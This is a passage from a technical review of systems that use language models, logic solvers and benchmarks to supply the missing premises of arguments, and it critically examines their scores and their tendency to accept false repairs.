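Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, give the annotators' job to a language model and test the result with logic. (This is Xuyao Feng, not the lead author of *VeriCoT*.) Their pipeline works as follows:

1. The language model DeepSeek v3.2 receives a premise and a claim, and writes one, two or three short statements that lead from one to the other.
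2. A parser turns each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, and a translator turns the graph into logical formulas.
3. An embedding model, which measures how similar two phrases are, compares parts of the claim with parts of the premises. The pipeline treats parts as identical if their similarity is above a threshold. Another model flags parts that conflict.
4. A solver tests whether the premises entail the claim, contradict it or do neither.

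The matching in step 3 also supplies missing premises. In Feng and Hunter's example, "a tiger is walking" matches "a tiger is moving" with a similarity of 0.85, above the threshold of 0.6. This match is reasonable because anything that walks is moving. But similarity is symmetric, so the same match would also allow "a tiger is walking" to be inferred from "a tiger is moving", which is wrong if the tiger is running. The pipeline shows its matches, so a reader could catch such an error.

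The same prompt also asks the model for an unhelpful chain, which starts from the premise and ends in something that is neutral toward the claim or contradicts it. The solver should accept the claim when it gets the helpful chain and reject it when it gets the unhelpful one. Feng and Hunter took their items from two existing datasets, one of debate arguments and one of short everyday stories, in which each item comes with two candidate premises. In one story, Jane teaches piano but spends the morning with coffee and a book. The helpful premise is that none of her students had a lesson that day, and the unhelpful one is that two students came early.

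Feng and Hunter report how often the solver accepted claims that it should accept, using 250 items from each dataset:

| Added premises | Stories | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| The dataset's own helpful premise | 52.0% | 29.2% |
| One generated statement | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| Two generated statements | 66.0% | 49.6% |
| Three generated statements | 71.6% | 56.0% |

The solver accepted about half of the stories with no added premise, which shows that the matching is permissive. Adding the datasets' own premises barely raised the acceptance rate, while adding generated statements raised it a good deal. The generated statements may bridge the gap better, or they may just share more wording with the claim and give the matching more text to work with. Because the table contains only claims that should pass, a pipeline that accepted everything would score 100%.

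The comparison with unhelpful chains is more informative. Feng and Hunter report F1 scores, which combine the share of a pipeline's "entailed" verdicts that are right with the share of entailed claims it finds. Half of their chains were helpful and half unhelpful, so a pipeline that accepted everything would score 0.67 for entailment. With three generated statements, their pipeline scored 0.67 on the stories and 0.58 on the debates. For non-entailment, where rejecting everything would also score 0.67, its best scores were 0.75 and 0.72. The pipeline distinguishes the two kinds of chain to some extent, but not reliably. These scores are also the best from a range of thresholds that Feng and Hunter tried on the same items.

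Even a perfect score would not show that the pipeline can catch false repairs. An unhelpful chain leads away from the claim, as "the payment term is 60 days" does for the invoice step, but the solver should accept a false repair because it leads to the claim, as "the payment term is 30 days" does. Feng and Hunter do not report checking whether the helpful statements were true. They note that they tested the classification of fixed candidates, not unrestricted generation.

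*Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) describes a second pipeline, which tells the model in advance whether the premise supports or attacks the claim. The test items come from 112 short argumentative texts in which experts had marked these relations, and consist of 140 supporting, 140 attacking and 140 unrelated pairs. The best accuracy was 42.6% without generated premises, 51.2% with one, and 55.5% with a chain of four. Guessing would give about 33%.

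The model had the answer when it wrote the premises, and it wrote none for the unrelated pairs. The gain therefore shows how well the pipeline can express a known relation in logic, which was Feng and Hunter's aim, but not that it can discover the relation. A checker that asks a model to justify every step in effect treats every step as following, including the bad ones.

Longer chains also contain more claims that could be false. One item argues that landfills are a bad way to handle trash because they smell. The one-premise version adds only that odor is a negative environmental impact. The longer chain includes claims about poor decomposition, harmful gases, air pollution, health hazards and inadequate waste management. The solver's scores mostly rise with the number of statements, but a reader has to check every one.

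### Asking people about a proposed premise

People may find it easier to judge a premise than to write one. Pastor and Oostdijk's validators agreed with the annotators more often than the annotators agreed among themselves. But the validators had seen the annotations first, so Pastor and Oostdijk do not take this as evidence that the majority was right. They also describe a study of Italian campaign slogans from 2006, in which voters did not object to implied claims but found the same claims implausible when pilot versions stated them outright. If that holds more generally, showing people a missing premise gives them a chance to object to it.

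Some checkers ask another language model to rate proposed premises. Dillig, Dillig and Aiken (2012), in *Automated Error Diagnosis Using Abductive Inference*, asked programmers instead. Their tool analyzes C programs and tries to prove that a condition written into the code always holds. When the proof fails, either the program has a bug or the tool is missing a fact, and the programmer has to work out which. The verdict "neither" is ambiguous in the same way.

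Their tool uses abduction to look for both a missing fact that would prove the program correct and one that would prove it faulty. In their opening example, the program must show that k + i + j exceeds 2n after a loop. The tool has worked out that k is at least 0 and that i is greater than n, but it has lost the information it needs about j. It finds that the proof would go through if j were at least n, and that the program would fail if i + j could be negative when a certain option is off. It then asks the programmer the question it estimates will be easier to answer, here whether j is always at least n at that point. If the programmer says yes, the tool dismisses the warning. If the programmer says no, it records that as a new fact and, if the matter is still unresolved, computes another question.

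Dillig and colleagues recruited 56 professional programmers through a freelancing site, paid them $40 each, and excluded those who got any of three diagnostic questions wrong, which left 49. The 11 test programs had 66 to 363 lines. Five contained real bugs and six had only false alarms. For each program, participants were randomly assigned either to classify the warning unaided or to answer one to three questions from the tool.

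| Average over the 11 programs | Unaided | With the tool's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 32.9% | 89.6% |
| Wrong | 51.1% | 7.3% |
| "I don't know" | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Time per program | 293 seconds | 55 seconds |

The difference is large, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the programmers with the tool were better to begin with. But the programs were short, and six came from the developers' own test suite. The tool also accepts the answers it gets without checking them. On the five programs with real bugs, between 4% and 16% of the participants who used it still called the bug a false alarm, because they had approved a false premise or rejected a true one.

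The tool asked narrow questions that could be answered from the code. For a program taken from the Unix utility chroot, one of the paper's authors needed about half an hour to establish unaided that the warning was a false alarm. The tool asked only whether a certain variable was always greater than zero after a loop, which a programmer could settle by reading three lines. Similarly, anyone who has the contract can check whether an invoice's payment term is at most 37 days. But a person asked to approve the premise that paranoia causes war would have little to go on except their own opinion.

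## Benchmarks that delete a premise and ask for it back

People who annotate real arguments disagree about which premises are missing, so there is no answer key for scoring a system. Benchmark designers get around this by taking an argument they know to be valid, removing one premise, and counting how often a system recovers it. In the invoice example, a designer would delete the payment term and score "30 days" as correct.

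### Items built from rules

It is easiest to be sure of the answer in a small artificial world. Young, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *AbductionRules*, used a program to write lists of facts and rules in plain English. One item has 13 facts and six rules about animals, and the system has to explain the observation "The squirrel is round":

1. Only one of the six rules leads to "round": things that are smart, kind and quiet are also round.
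2. The facts include "The squirrel is quiet" and "The squirrel is kind".
3. The missing premise is therefore "The squirrel is smart".

The answer must be a fact, so the bare conditional does not qualify. "The squirrel is round" would also complete the argument, but it is not in the answer key.

A harder version adds two rival rules for most of the original ones. One rival needs two unstated facts and the other needs three, so the system has to follow the minimality restriction from logic and prefer the explanation with the fewest assumptions.

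Young and colleagues trained copies of the language model T5 on different versions of the data. Each copy scored 100% on new items of the kind it had trained on. Copies trained on animal items also scored at least 92% on easier animal items, but scores usually fell sharply on harder ones. A copy trained on animal items without rival rules scored 50.1% on items that included them. One trained on the hardest animal items scored 0% on items about people, partly because it wrote answers such as "The Bob is small". When Young and colleagues stopped counting such harmless errors, it scored 36.5% on the hardest of those items. A copy trained on both the hardest animal items and simpler items about people scored at least 99% on every test set. Young and colleagues conclude that the models learned some general technique but also to exploit the structure of the data.

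Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, had earlier set a task that could have more than one right answer. The system received facts, rules and a claim that they did not prove, and had to list every fact that would complete the proof on its own, apart from the claim itself. Because a program had generated the items from logical formulas, Tafjord and colleagues could try every possible fact and use a theorem prover to check which ones worked. If none did, the correct answer was "None".

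After training on similar items, an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 gave exactly the right list of missing facts for 93.5% of the items in the harder of two test sets. Without further training, it also scored 83.5% on rule sets that people had written about birds and electrical circuits. But a system that always answered "None" would score at least 76% on those items, because they average 0.24 missing facts each, which means at least 76% of them have none.

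### Searching from both ends

Rule-based items use a small vocabulary and a few sentence patterns. Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Deduction with Incomplete Information*, tried to recover premises in freer English. They used EntailmentBank, a collection of proofs about elementary science in which each step combines short statements into a conclusion and the last conclusion is the statement to be proved.

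They made their training data by deleting each input of a step in turn. A step from premises x₁ and x₂ to a conclusion c gives two examples:

- from x₁ and c, write x₂
- from x₂ and c, write x₁

A model trained on these examples takes a conclusion and one premise and writes a second premise. Another model, trained on the same steps in their original direction, writes a conclusion from two premises.

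The search uses both models because the missing premise may be several steps from the goal. For example, one item has the goal "Earth is a celestial object located in the milky way galaxy". Its stated premises are that Earth is located in that galaxy and that a planet is a kind of celestial object. A system can work backward from the goal and the first premise to propose "Earth is a celestial object", then from that proposal and the second premise to reach the deleted premise, "Earth is a kind of planet".

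Each round of the full search has four parts:

1. Two scoring models choose the most promising pair of statements for a forward step and the most promising pair for a backward step.
2. The forward model writes up to 10 conclusions, and the backward model writes up to 40 candidate premises.
3. Filters remove repetitions and weak proposals.
4. The surviving statements become available for later steps. Forward conclusions can feed backward steps, but not the reverse, since a proof could otherwise rest on premises that the system had derived from the goal.

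The main filter is a round-trip test. Given a premise x and a conclusion c, the backward model proposes a second premise x′. The forward model then writes its own conclusion from x and x′ alone, and the proposal is kept only if that conclusion is close enough to c. Similarly, a forward step is kept only if the backward model can recover each input from the other input and the conclusion.

Sprague and colleagues point out that a system could "solve" every item by proposing the goal as the missing premise. They found no easy way to forbid this because they know of no principle for deciding when a statement is basic enough to be a premise. Instead, they repeatedly broke the goal down into simpler statements and checked whether the deleted premise was among them.

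They tested the method on 100 items from EntailmentBank and 100 from a new set of proofs about everyday conduct, such as whether someone should cover their mouth when coughing in public. These are the shares of deleted premises that each version recovered on the complete proofs:

| Method | Science | Everyday conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Forward steps only | 0% | 0% |
| Backward steps only | 37% | 12% |
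| Both | 39% | 13% |
| Both, with filters | 14% | 2% |
| One model that writes the premise directly, with no proof | 56% | 21% |

The filters removed many correct premises but improved the quality of the rest. Sprague and colleagues rated a sample of 200 steps and called a step valid only if the new premise was true and led to the conclusion. Among all steps the search explored, 72.5% were valid with the filters and 40.4% without them. In the best proofs that recovered the deleted premise, the figures were 87.0% and 52.8%. Each percentage is based on only about 50 steps, and the raters agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48).

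The model that wrote premises directly had the highest recovery rate, but some of that came from guessing. Sprague and colleagues hid the goal from a version of this model, which should make the task impossible, and it still recovered 32% of the premises. For example, given four statements about the sun and the earth, it produced the missing premise, "The moon orbits the earth", word for word. The model had apparently learned which kinds of statement tend to be missing.

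The round-trip test does not look for false premises either, as Sprague and colleagues acknowledge. It checks whether a premise leads back to the conclusion, and "the payment term is 30 days" does that even if the contract sets a different term. It also relies on trained models, whose judgments are looser than entailment. In one case, "Birds do not have fur" passed as the link between "A reptile does not have fur" and a conclusion about "the taxonomic groups bird and reptile", although nothing stated that these are taxonomic groups.

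### Scores in 2026

Language models can now attempt these tasks without special training. Salimi and colleagues included three tests of missing facts in their April 2026 survey. They gave each model one fixed prompt per test and used 400 items from ProofWriter, 250 from AbductionRules and 250 from NeuLR. NeuLR strips out familiar topics so that common sense cannot help. An answer counted as correct if it matched the key exactly. For ProofWriter they also report F1, which gives credit for a partly correct list.

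| Model | ProofWriter, exact | ProofWriter, F1 | AbductionRules, exact | NeuLR, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.5% | 61.6 | 99.6% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 34.5 | 95.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.2% | 34.1 | 92.4% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 4.7% | 35.9 | 89.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 9.7% | 26.5 | 86.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.0% | 0.3 | 20.0% | 10.0% |

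The best model has nearly solved AbductionRules, where one short fact is missing. Its ProofWriter score is far below the 93.5% that T5 reached in 2020, but the two figures are not comparable because T5 had trained on items of the same kind. The test sets also differ. Salimi and colleagues drew equal numbers of items from each proof length from one to five steps, whereas the original test set has few long proofs, and T5 also missed more facts on long proofs.

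The survey also shows how much easier it is to recognize an explanation than to write one, and a checker that supplies its own premises has to write them. GPT-5.4 included the correct diagnosis in its top three for 98.7% of patient cases when given a list of candidates, but for only 63.0% when it had to name three diagnoses itself.

### Right answers that are not in the key

Exact matching penalizes a system for any sufficient premise that the key leaves out. An example that Tafjord and colleagues print in their appendix shows how easily this can happen. The claim to prove is "Dave is rough", and the relevant rules are:

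- All smart people are rough.
- All white people are smart.
- If someone is young then they are smart.

The printed answer contains two facts, "Dave is young" and "Dave is smart". But "Dave is white" also works, because it makes him smart and therefore rough. If the key really omits it, a system that found all three facts would fail on exact match and get an F1 score of 0.8, since two of its three answers are in the key and it found both facts in the key. A system that gave only "Dave is smart" would also fail on exact match, with an F1 of 0.67.

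The wording of the prompt can cause the same kind of error. Salimi and colleagues asked for every fact that, on its own, would make the claim provable, but did not mention that the answer key excludes the claim itself. A model that listed the claim, "Dave is rough", would be following the instructions, but it would apparently get no credit for the item unless the scoring removed that line.

More than one premise can fill a gap, and the papers handle this in different ways. Tafjord and colleagues try to list every sufficient fact in the key, which is possible only because their vocabulary is small. Young and colleagues design each item to have one simplest answer. For free text, Sprague and colleagues accept a premise if a score combining word overlap and entailment reaches 0.7 out of 1. Three members of that team checked 100 of the matches by hand and agreed with 82% for the filtered system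 and 68% for the unfiltered one.

Such measures make errors in both directions. "If a person damages someone else, then that person should not have done that" scored only 0.57 against "You should not do something that harms someone else", so it did not count as a match. "Birds that eat nectar eat nectar" scored 0.72 against "Some birds eat nectar" and did count, although it is always true and so cannot repair an argument.

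For NeuLR, Salimi and colleagues add a score for how many characters an answer shares with the answer key. The smallest Qwen model scored 61.7 on this measure, though only 10.0% of its answers were exactly right. Character overlap is a poor guide to whether a premise will do. "The payment term is 30 days" and "The payment term is 60 days" differ in one character out of 27, but only the 30-day term makes the invoice overdue on 10 April.

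For items with formal rules, a designer could instead use a solver to check the fact the system proposes. The solver would accept every sufficient answer, including those missing from the key, but it would also accept the claim itself, so the designer would still need restrictions like those logicians use.

### Training a model to find explanations

Much of the group behind the survey later asked whether training could improve this ability in general. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, published in August, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The model writes four answers to each problem, and training makes those that score above the average of the four more likely.

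The reward is the average of three parts:

- *Correctness* is 1 if the final answer passes an automatic check, and 0 otherwise.
- *Coverage* is the share of details in the problem that the written reasoning accounts for.
- *Direction* is 1 if the reasoning moves from evidence to explanation, 0 if it assumes the explanation and works back, and 0.5 if it is mixed.

Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, scores coverage and direction. A correct answer whose reasoning covers two of three details in a mixed direction earns (1 + 2/3 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.72. A wrong answer earns 0.67 if its reasoning gets full marks for coverage and direction, twice what a correct answer earns if its reasoning gets zero for both. The reward therefore favors reasoning that looks like good abduction, even though such reasoning can support a wrong premise.

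The training data consisted of 2,400 items from seven sources, 480 of them used for validation. In three of the sources, including AbductionRules, the model has to write a missing fact or rule. In the other four, it chooses or evaluates an explanation. Salimi and colleagues then tested the models on 11 other tasks. They report an average gain of 7.4 percentage points over the original models and 2.7 points over models trained with the correctness reward alone. The largest gain was 30.8 points, on murder mysteries, but the correctness reward alone produced a gain of 30.0 points there.

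Only one of the 11 tasks asks for a missing fact. It is NeuLR, with 400 items, and three of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Before training | Correctness reward only | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.00% | 38.75% | 40.50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 31.50% | 33.00% | 35.50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29.00% | 30.25% | 32.25% |

The gains are consistent but small. The two extra rewards add only about 2 points to each model, and with 400 items, each score has a standard error of more than 2 points. The choice of training data mattered at least as much. DeepSeek's model reached 41.25% on NeuLR when trained only on the three sources that require writing a fact or rule, which was better than with the full mixture. Salimi and colleagues also trained two models on general reasoning problems with the correctness reward. They scored 37.75% and 34.25%, about the same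 as after training on explanations with that reward. The evidence that training specifically on abduction helps on this task is therefore weak.

The test setup can matter more than the training. The survey reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scored 10.8% on NeuLR, while the version in the later study scored 29.00% before any training. Much of the difference may be because the survey's prompt asked only for the missing fact, while the later study had its models reason first.

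Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that a language model judged the reasoning in both training and evaluation, so the reported improvements in the reasoning itself may partly reflect that judge's preferences.

### What a high score leaves open

Nearly every item in these benchmarks has a correct repair, because the designer started from a valid inference or generated the item so that one fact would complete it. The prompt often implies this too. For example, the survey's prompt for AbductionRules states that the claim is not provable yet and asks for exactly one fact that would make it provable. A system that finds a way to justify any claim can score 100%, and the test does not penalize it for justifying a false one.

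A benchmark made only from valid arguments would never include the invoice step with a 60-day contract, so its score cannot show whether a system would repair that step too. To test this, an experimenter has to include incorrect steps, for example by planting errors.

ProofWriter is a partial exception, because about 30% of its test questions appear to have the answer "None". The trained T5 model got about 98% of these right, so a model can learn to decline to supply a fact. But "None" means only that no single added fact is enough. If the squirrel's facts included "quiet" but not "kind", proving that it is round would take two more facts, so the answer would be "None" even if the squirrel were smart, kind and round. Salimi and colleagues appear to have left out the "None" questions, since they drew their sample only from questions that a single added fact can prove.

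## Experiments that combine a solver with a model's common knowledge

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 penalize a system, at least sometimes, for justifying a false claim. Most pose true-or-false questions that the stated facts leave undecided, let a language model supply the missing common knowledge, and score the final answer. A system that supplies "30 days" and concludes that the invoice was overdue loses a point if the correct answer is that it was not.

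### Starting from what is already certain

*A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues, January 2026) describes a method called ARGOS, which treats each basic fact as a variable that is true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, and the backbone of a problem is the set of literals that are true whenever all the premises are true. Suppose the premises are "the invoice is dated 3 March", "if it is dated 3 March, it belongs to the first quarter" and "Ann or Bo approved it". The backbone contains "the invoice is dated 3 March" and "it belongs to the first quarter", but not "Ann approved it", because Bo may have approved it alone.

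The backbone tells the search where a new rule will have an effect. ARGOS adds rules of the form "if L₁ and L₂, then R", where L₁ and L₂ come from the backbone and the language model proposes R. Since L₁ and L₂ are certain, R becomes certain too and joins the backbone. A rule that started from "Ann approved it" might never apply. The loop runs as follows:

1. A solver tests whether the premises and the rules added so far entail the statement in question or its negation. If they entail either, ARGOS returns that answer. Otherwise the solver computes the backbone.
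2. The language model answers the question five times. If the answers agree strongly enough, ARGOS returns the majority answer. The required level of agreement starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 each round.
3. ARGOS picks one or two literals from the backbone, starting with those that share people or things with the most other literals. The model completes the sentence "L₁ and L₂ imply ...", and may introduce new facts in doing so.
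4. The model scores the rule for common sense and for relevance. ARGOS adds the first rule that scores above 0.3 on both and returns to step 1. If no rule qualifies, it returns the majority answer.

The paper illustrates this with a children's worksheet about the arctic fox, whose coat turns white in winter. The question is whether the coat turns white because white absorbs the sun and is warmer. In a hypothetical run, ARGOS adds three rules: if the fox turns white, it reflects the sun; if it reflects the sun, it does not absorb it; and if the fox is white and does not absorb the sun, then white does not absorb the sun. The conclusion of the last rule contradicts the claim that white absorbs the sun, so the answer is "false". That rule is also the weakest of the three, because it generalizes about a color from one animal.

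The prompt that generates rules does not include the question, so the model has no conclusion to justify. The filter is more doubtful. For most datasets, it scores a rule by the probability the model gives to "No" when asked whether the rule seems contradictory. The threshold is 0.3, so a rule can pass even if the model considers it more likely than not to be contradictory. "If the invoice is dated 3 March, it was overdue on 10 April" would probably pass because it is not contradictory. When Cotnareanu and colleagues reviewed 50 proposed rules by hand, they found that the common-sense filter had classified 76% of them correctly.

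Cotnareanu and colleagues also prove that the answer does not depend on which common-sense claims ARGOS adds, as long as those claims are consistent with one another and with the premises. This is a strong condition, since a 30-day term and a 60-day term are both ordinary but give opposite answers about the invoice. The loop does not use the solver to enforce the condition. On their lab's page, they explain that a language model judges whether a new rule contradicts the premises or common sense.

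### What the added rules contributed

The hardest of the six datasets were these three:

- FOLIO consists of logic problems written by people. Annotators replaced a phrase with an equivalent one, such as "NBA player" with "pro basketball player", so that a solver needs a rule to connect them.
- CLUTRR asks about family relationships in short stories and does not state the rules of kinship.
- QUAIL tests reading comprehension with texts taken from websites.

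With the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the methods answered these shares of questions correctly:

| Method | FOLIO | CLUTRR | QUAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver with no added rules (SAT-LM) | 43% | 50% | 53% |
| Rules that link only facts already in the question (LLM-Tres) | 63% | 51% | 60% |
| One chain of thought | 68% | 68% | 65% |
| Majority of 20 chains | 71% | 69% | 68% |
| ARGOS | 81% | 76% | 82% |
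| ARGOS without the model's vote | 59% | 72% | Not reported |

On the other three datasets, ARGOS did about as well as a majority vote over 20 reasoning chains. Its lead over that baseline on FOLIO shrank from 10 points to 3 with the 70-billion-parameter model, so stronger models may need this help less.

This version of FOLIO has only 108 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points. The paper's intervals are too narrow, at about one point to either side. When ARGOS picked variables at random instead of using the backbone, it scored 79%, which differs from its score with the backbone by about two problems. The evidence that the backbone improves accuracy is therefore weak.

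Without the vote (last row of the table), ARGOS did worse on FOLIO than a single chain of thought. The full version must therefore get many of its right answers from the model rather than from a proof. The model has the added rules in its prompt but may or may not rely on them. CLUTRR is different because a few kinship rules, such as "the mother of a person's sister is also that person's mother", are enough to answer most of its questions.

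CLUTRR also allows a better test of the rules because its kinship rules are known. Cotnareanu and colleagues put them back and found that nothing ARGOS had added changed the result. For 65% of the questions, ARGOS had added at least one new fact that appears in the full proof. In a separate comparison on the same dataset with the larger model, ARGOS turned 112 wrong answers into right ones and 35 right answers into wrong ones.

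These flips show that the rules help on average, but not that each rule is true, since there are only two possible answers and a false rule can lead to the right one. Cotnareanu and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning behind right answers on FOLIO by hand. The reasoning was correct in 85% of cases for ARGOS and 72% for single chains, and whenever the solver settled the question, all the added rules were correct. But they examined only problems that ARGOS answered correctly, which leaves out the false rules that produced wrong answers.

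### Completing a proof with few premises

Mo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World LLM Logical Reasoning*, work backward from the conclusion. Their method, OpenIKLR, was presented at the machine learning conference ICML and has separate checks for logic and fact:

1. A language model translates the facts and the conclusion into logical formulas, and the theorem prover Prover9 looks for a proof. If it finds one, the answer is "true".
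2. If not, the model reads the failed proof and writes between one and four premises to complete it, using as few as possible.
3. The prover tries again. If it fails, the model makes another attempt.
4. If it succeeds, the model translates the new premises back into English and judges whether each is likely to be true in the real world. If all of them pass, the answer is "true". If any fail, the model revises them.
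5. After four unsuccessful attempts, the answer is "false" if the prover accepted the premises in at least three of them. Otherwise OpenIKLR uses the model's own chain-of-thought answer.

In the paper's example, a nail is made of iron and the question is whether it can conduct electricity. The model first adds "Iron can conduct electricity", but the prover still fails because no premise connects a material to the objects made from it. The model then adds that objects conduct electricity if they are made of conductive material. The prover then succeeds, and both added premises pass the fact check.

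Mo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 identify premises that state common knowledge in two sets of logic problems, FOLIO and Multi-LogiEval. They deleted up to four such premises per problem and made versions in which 90%, 70% or 50% of the problems were incomplete. On the 90% version of FOLIO, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy was 83.4% with chain of thought and 90.8% with OpenIKLR, while GPT-5's was 80.3% and 84.5%. On Multi-LogiEval, OpenIKLR improved accuracy by 18 points with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 14 points with GPT-5.

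Accuracy hides a difference between true and false conclusions. The published accuracy, recall and F1 scores for the 90% version of Multi-LogiEval fit 699 problems, 575 with one answer and 124 with the other. If recall refers to the true conclusions, as seems likely, the scores imply these counts:

| Model and method | Accuracy | True conclusions judged correctly (of 575) | False conclusions judged wrongly (of 124) |
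|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, chain of thought | 50.6% | 246 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, OpenIKLR | 68.5% | 399 | 44 |
| GPT-5, chain of thought | 52.8% | 259 | 14 |
| GPT-5, OpenIKLR | 67.0% | 416 | 72 |

OpenIKLR finds many more true conclusions, but it also accepts many more false ones. With GPT-5 it was wrong about 58% of the false conclusions. Always answering "true" would score 82% on this test, more than any method in the paper. On FOLIO, where true and false conclusions are closer to equal in number, the error rate on false conclusions rose from about 9% to 13% with DeepSeek and from about 4% to 19% with GPT-5.

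The design probably explains much of this. The prompt tells the model to write premises from which the prover can infer the conclusion, and no prompt asks for premises that would refute it. The answer "false" means only that the model failed to find believable support or that its chain of thought concluded that the answer was false. If OpenIKLR's fallback answers match those of the chain-of-thought baseline, at least 28 of DeepSeek's 44 errors on false conclusions came from proofs.

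The fact check catches many bad premises. It rejected 80% of the completions that the prover had accepted in the first round and 44% in the fourth, and removing it lowered DeepSeek's accuracy on Multi-LogiEval from 68.5% to 64.3%. But its prompt is lenient, accepting claims that are plausible or commonly observed, and each retry gives a false premise another chance to pass. The check also judges each premise without seeing the problem, so it would probably accept "Invoices are payable within 30 days" even if the case concerned an unusual customer.

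The premise sets are minimal only in that the prompt asks for few premises; the prover does not test whether each one is needed. On FOLIO's 90% version, this request cut the average number of premises that the model Qwen3-235B added from 11.2 to 1.8, and accuracy rose from 76.3% to 85.1%. But the measured factual accuracy of the premises fell from 97.7% to 81.0%, probably because each premise has to be stronger when only one or two must fill the whole gap. The difference is smaller for whole lists if these percentages refer to individual premises and errors are independent. Every premise would then be true in about 77% of the long lists and 69% of the short ones.

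Mo and colleagues also argue mathematically that the bound on the error rate is lower for smaller sets. The argument starts from a distribution that gives smaller sets more weight, so it is not independent support for preferring them.

OpenIKLR was also tested on legal questions, where the model supplies the relevant statutes from memory and then judges whether they are authentic. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 79.3% to 85.6% on 300 Chinese cases and from 57.0% to 59.4% on a task about US law. Neither step requires the text of the statute, so a user would still have to look it up.

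Because Mo and colleagues deleted the premises themselves, they could have compared each premise OpenIKLR supplied with the deleted one. They report answers and factual accuracy instead, so the results do not show how often OpenIKLR recovered the deleted premise.

### Sampling different assumptions

ARGOS assumes that there is one consistent body of common sense. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues, May 2026) drops that assumption. Its method, PACS, estimates what share of people would judge a statement to be true.

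Let S be the stated facts, c the statement and L(R) the beliefs of a person R. The paper defines the "abductive probability" of c as the average, over people, of a quantity that is 1 if S and L(R) together entail c and 0 if they do not. It assumes that each person's beliefs are consistent and sufficient to decide the question. PACS cannot ask everyone, so a language model writes K sets of assumptions, L₁ to L_K, and the estimate is the share of them that lead to c:

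estimate = (number of sets that, with S, entail c) / K

If the estimate is above 0.5, PACS answers "true".

The paper's example is whether to bring a gift to a birthday party when nobody has given instructions about gifts. Suppose that the model writes these five sets of assumptions:

| Assumption | Bring a gift? |
|---|---|
| Guests bring gifts to birthday parties | Yes |
| Hosts who want gifts say so | No |
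| It is rude to arrive with nothing | Yes |
| Adults do not expect birthday gifts, and the host is an adult | No |
| Close friends always bring something, and the guest is a close friend | Yes |

Three of the five lead to "yes", so the estimate is 0.6 and the answer is "true". The sample is small, though, and even if only 40% of people would bring a gift, five independent samples would give a majority for "yes" about 32% of the time.

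To reach conclusions quickly, PACS prioritizes assumptions that leave few possibilities open. It scores each step by multiplying the number of remaining true/false combinations by the number of undecided variables, then adding 1. Lower scores are better. Three undecided variables with no constraints score 8 × 3 + 1 = 25. Adding "if A, then B" rules out two combinations but fixes no variable, so the score is 6 × 3 + 1 = 19. Adding "A is true" instead lowers the score to 4 × 2 + 1 = 9. Strong premises therefore score better, although the weakest sufficient premise is the safest.

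Cotnareanu and colleagues prove that the order in which one asks a person about their beliefs does not change the probability of the conclusion, so the search can start with the most decisive question. But their program also selects among answers, because it samples several possible thoughts and keeps those with the best scores. It may drop a thought such as "a gift is optional", which settles little, even if many people would agree with it. The sampled paths also share steps, so they are not independent. Finally, the program saves a path when the model announces a final answer, whereas the formula counts only conclusions that follow logically.

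The accuracy results are good:

| Method | FOLIO, 8B model | QUAIL, 8B model | FOLIO, 70B model | QUAIL, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 20 chains | 71% | 70% | 77% | 75% |
| ARGOS | 78% | 73% | 80% | 80% |
| PACS | 82% | 80% | 88% | 84% |

On a third dataset, CosmosQA, PACS scored about the same as ARGOS. ARGOS's scores with the small model are lower than the 81% and 82% in its own paper, but they match that paper's results for runs that include failed translations. Part of PACS's lead may therefore come from handling bad translations better.

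Translation into formulas can also lose the question. In a sample prompt from the PACS paper, a parent does not walk a girl to the bus stop, and a student explains that she is old enough to go without supervision. The formulas record "she walks out alone" as a fact and the student's answer as "if she is old enough, she walks out alone". A conditional is true whenever its second part is true, so the answer follows from that fact, and so would "if she plays the violin, she walks out alone". The question was about the parent's reason, which the formulas do not represent.

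The experiments compare PACS with one official answer per question, not with the answers of a group of people. An estimate of 0.9 scores the same as one of 0.6, so the scores don't measure whether the probabilities are accurate. Even an accurate estimate would measure what people assume, while a checker has to determine whether the premise is true in the case at hand. Most people might assume that an invoice is payable within 30 days, and PACS would then treat it as overdue after 30 days whatever the contract says.

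### Looking for evidence in documents

*Abductive Inference in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Lin, 2025) proposes supplying missing premises in systems that retrieve documents before answering. A model first estimates whether the retrieved passages are sufficient. If they are not, a language model suggests missing premises, and the system checks them for contradictions and searches for outside support. It then answers using the premise with the highest score.

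The paper's example of a missing premise is "Socrates is mortal", given that Socrates is a man and all men are mortal. But that conclusion already follows from the two given statements, so no premise is missing. The scoring formula has a related flaw, since it gives a premise a higher score if the retrieved passages entail it. If the passages entail the premise, and the passages and the premise together entail the answer, then the passages entail the answer on their own.

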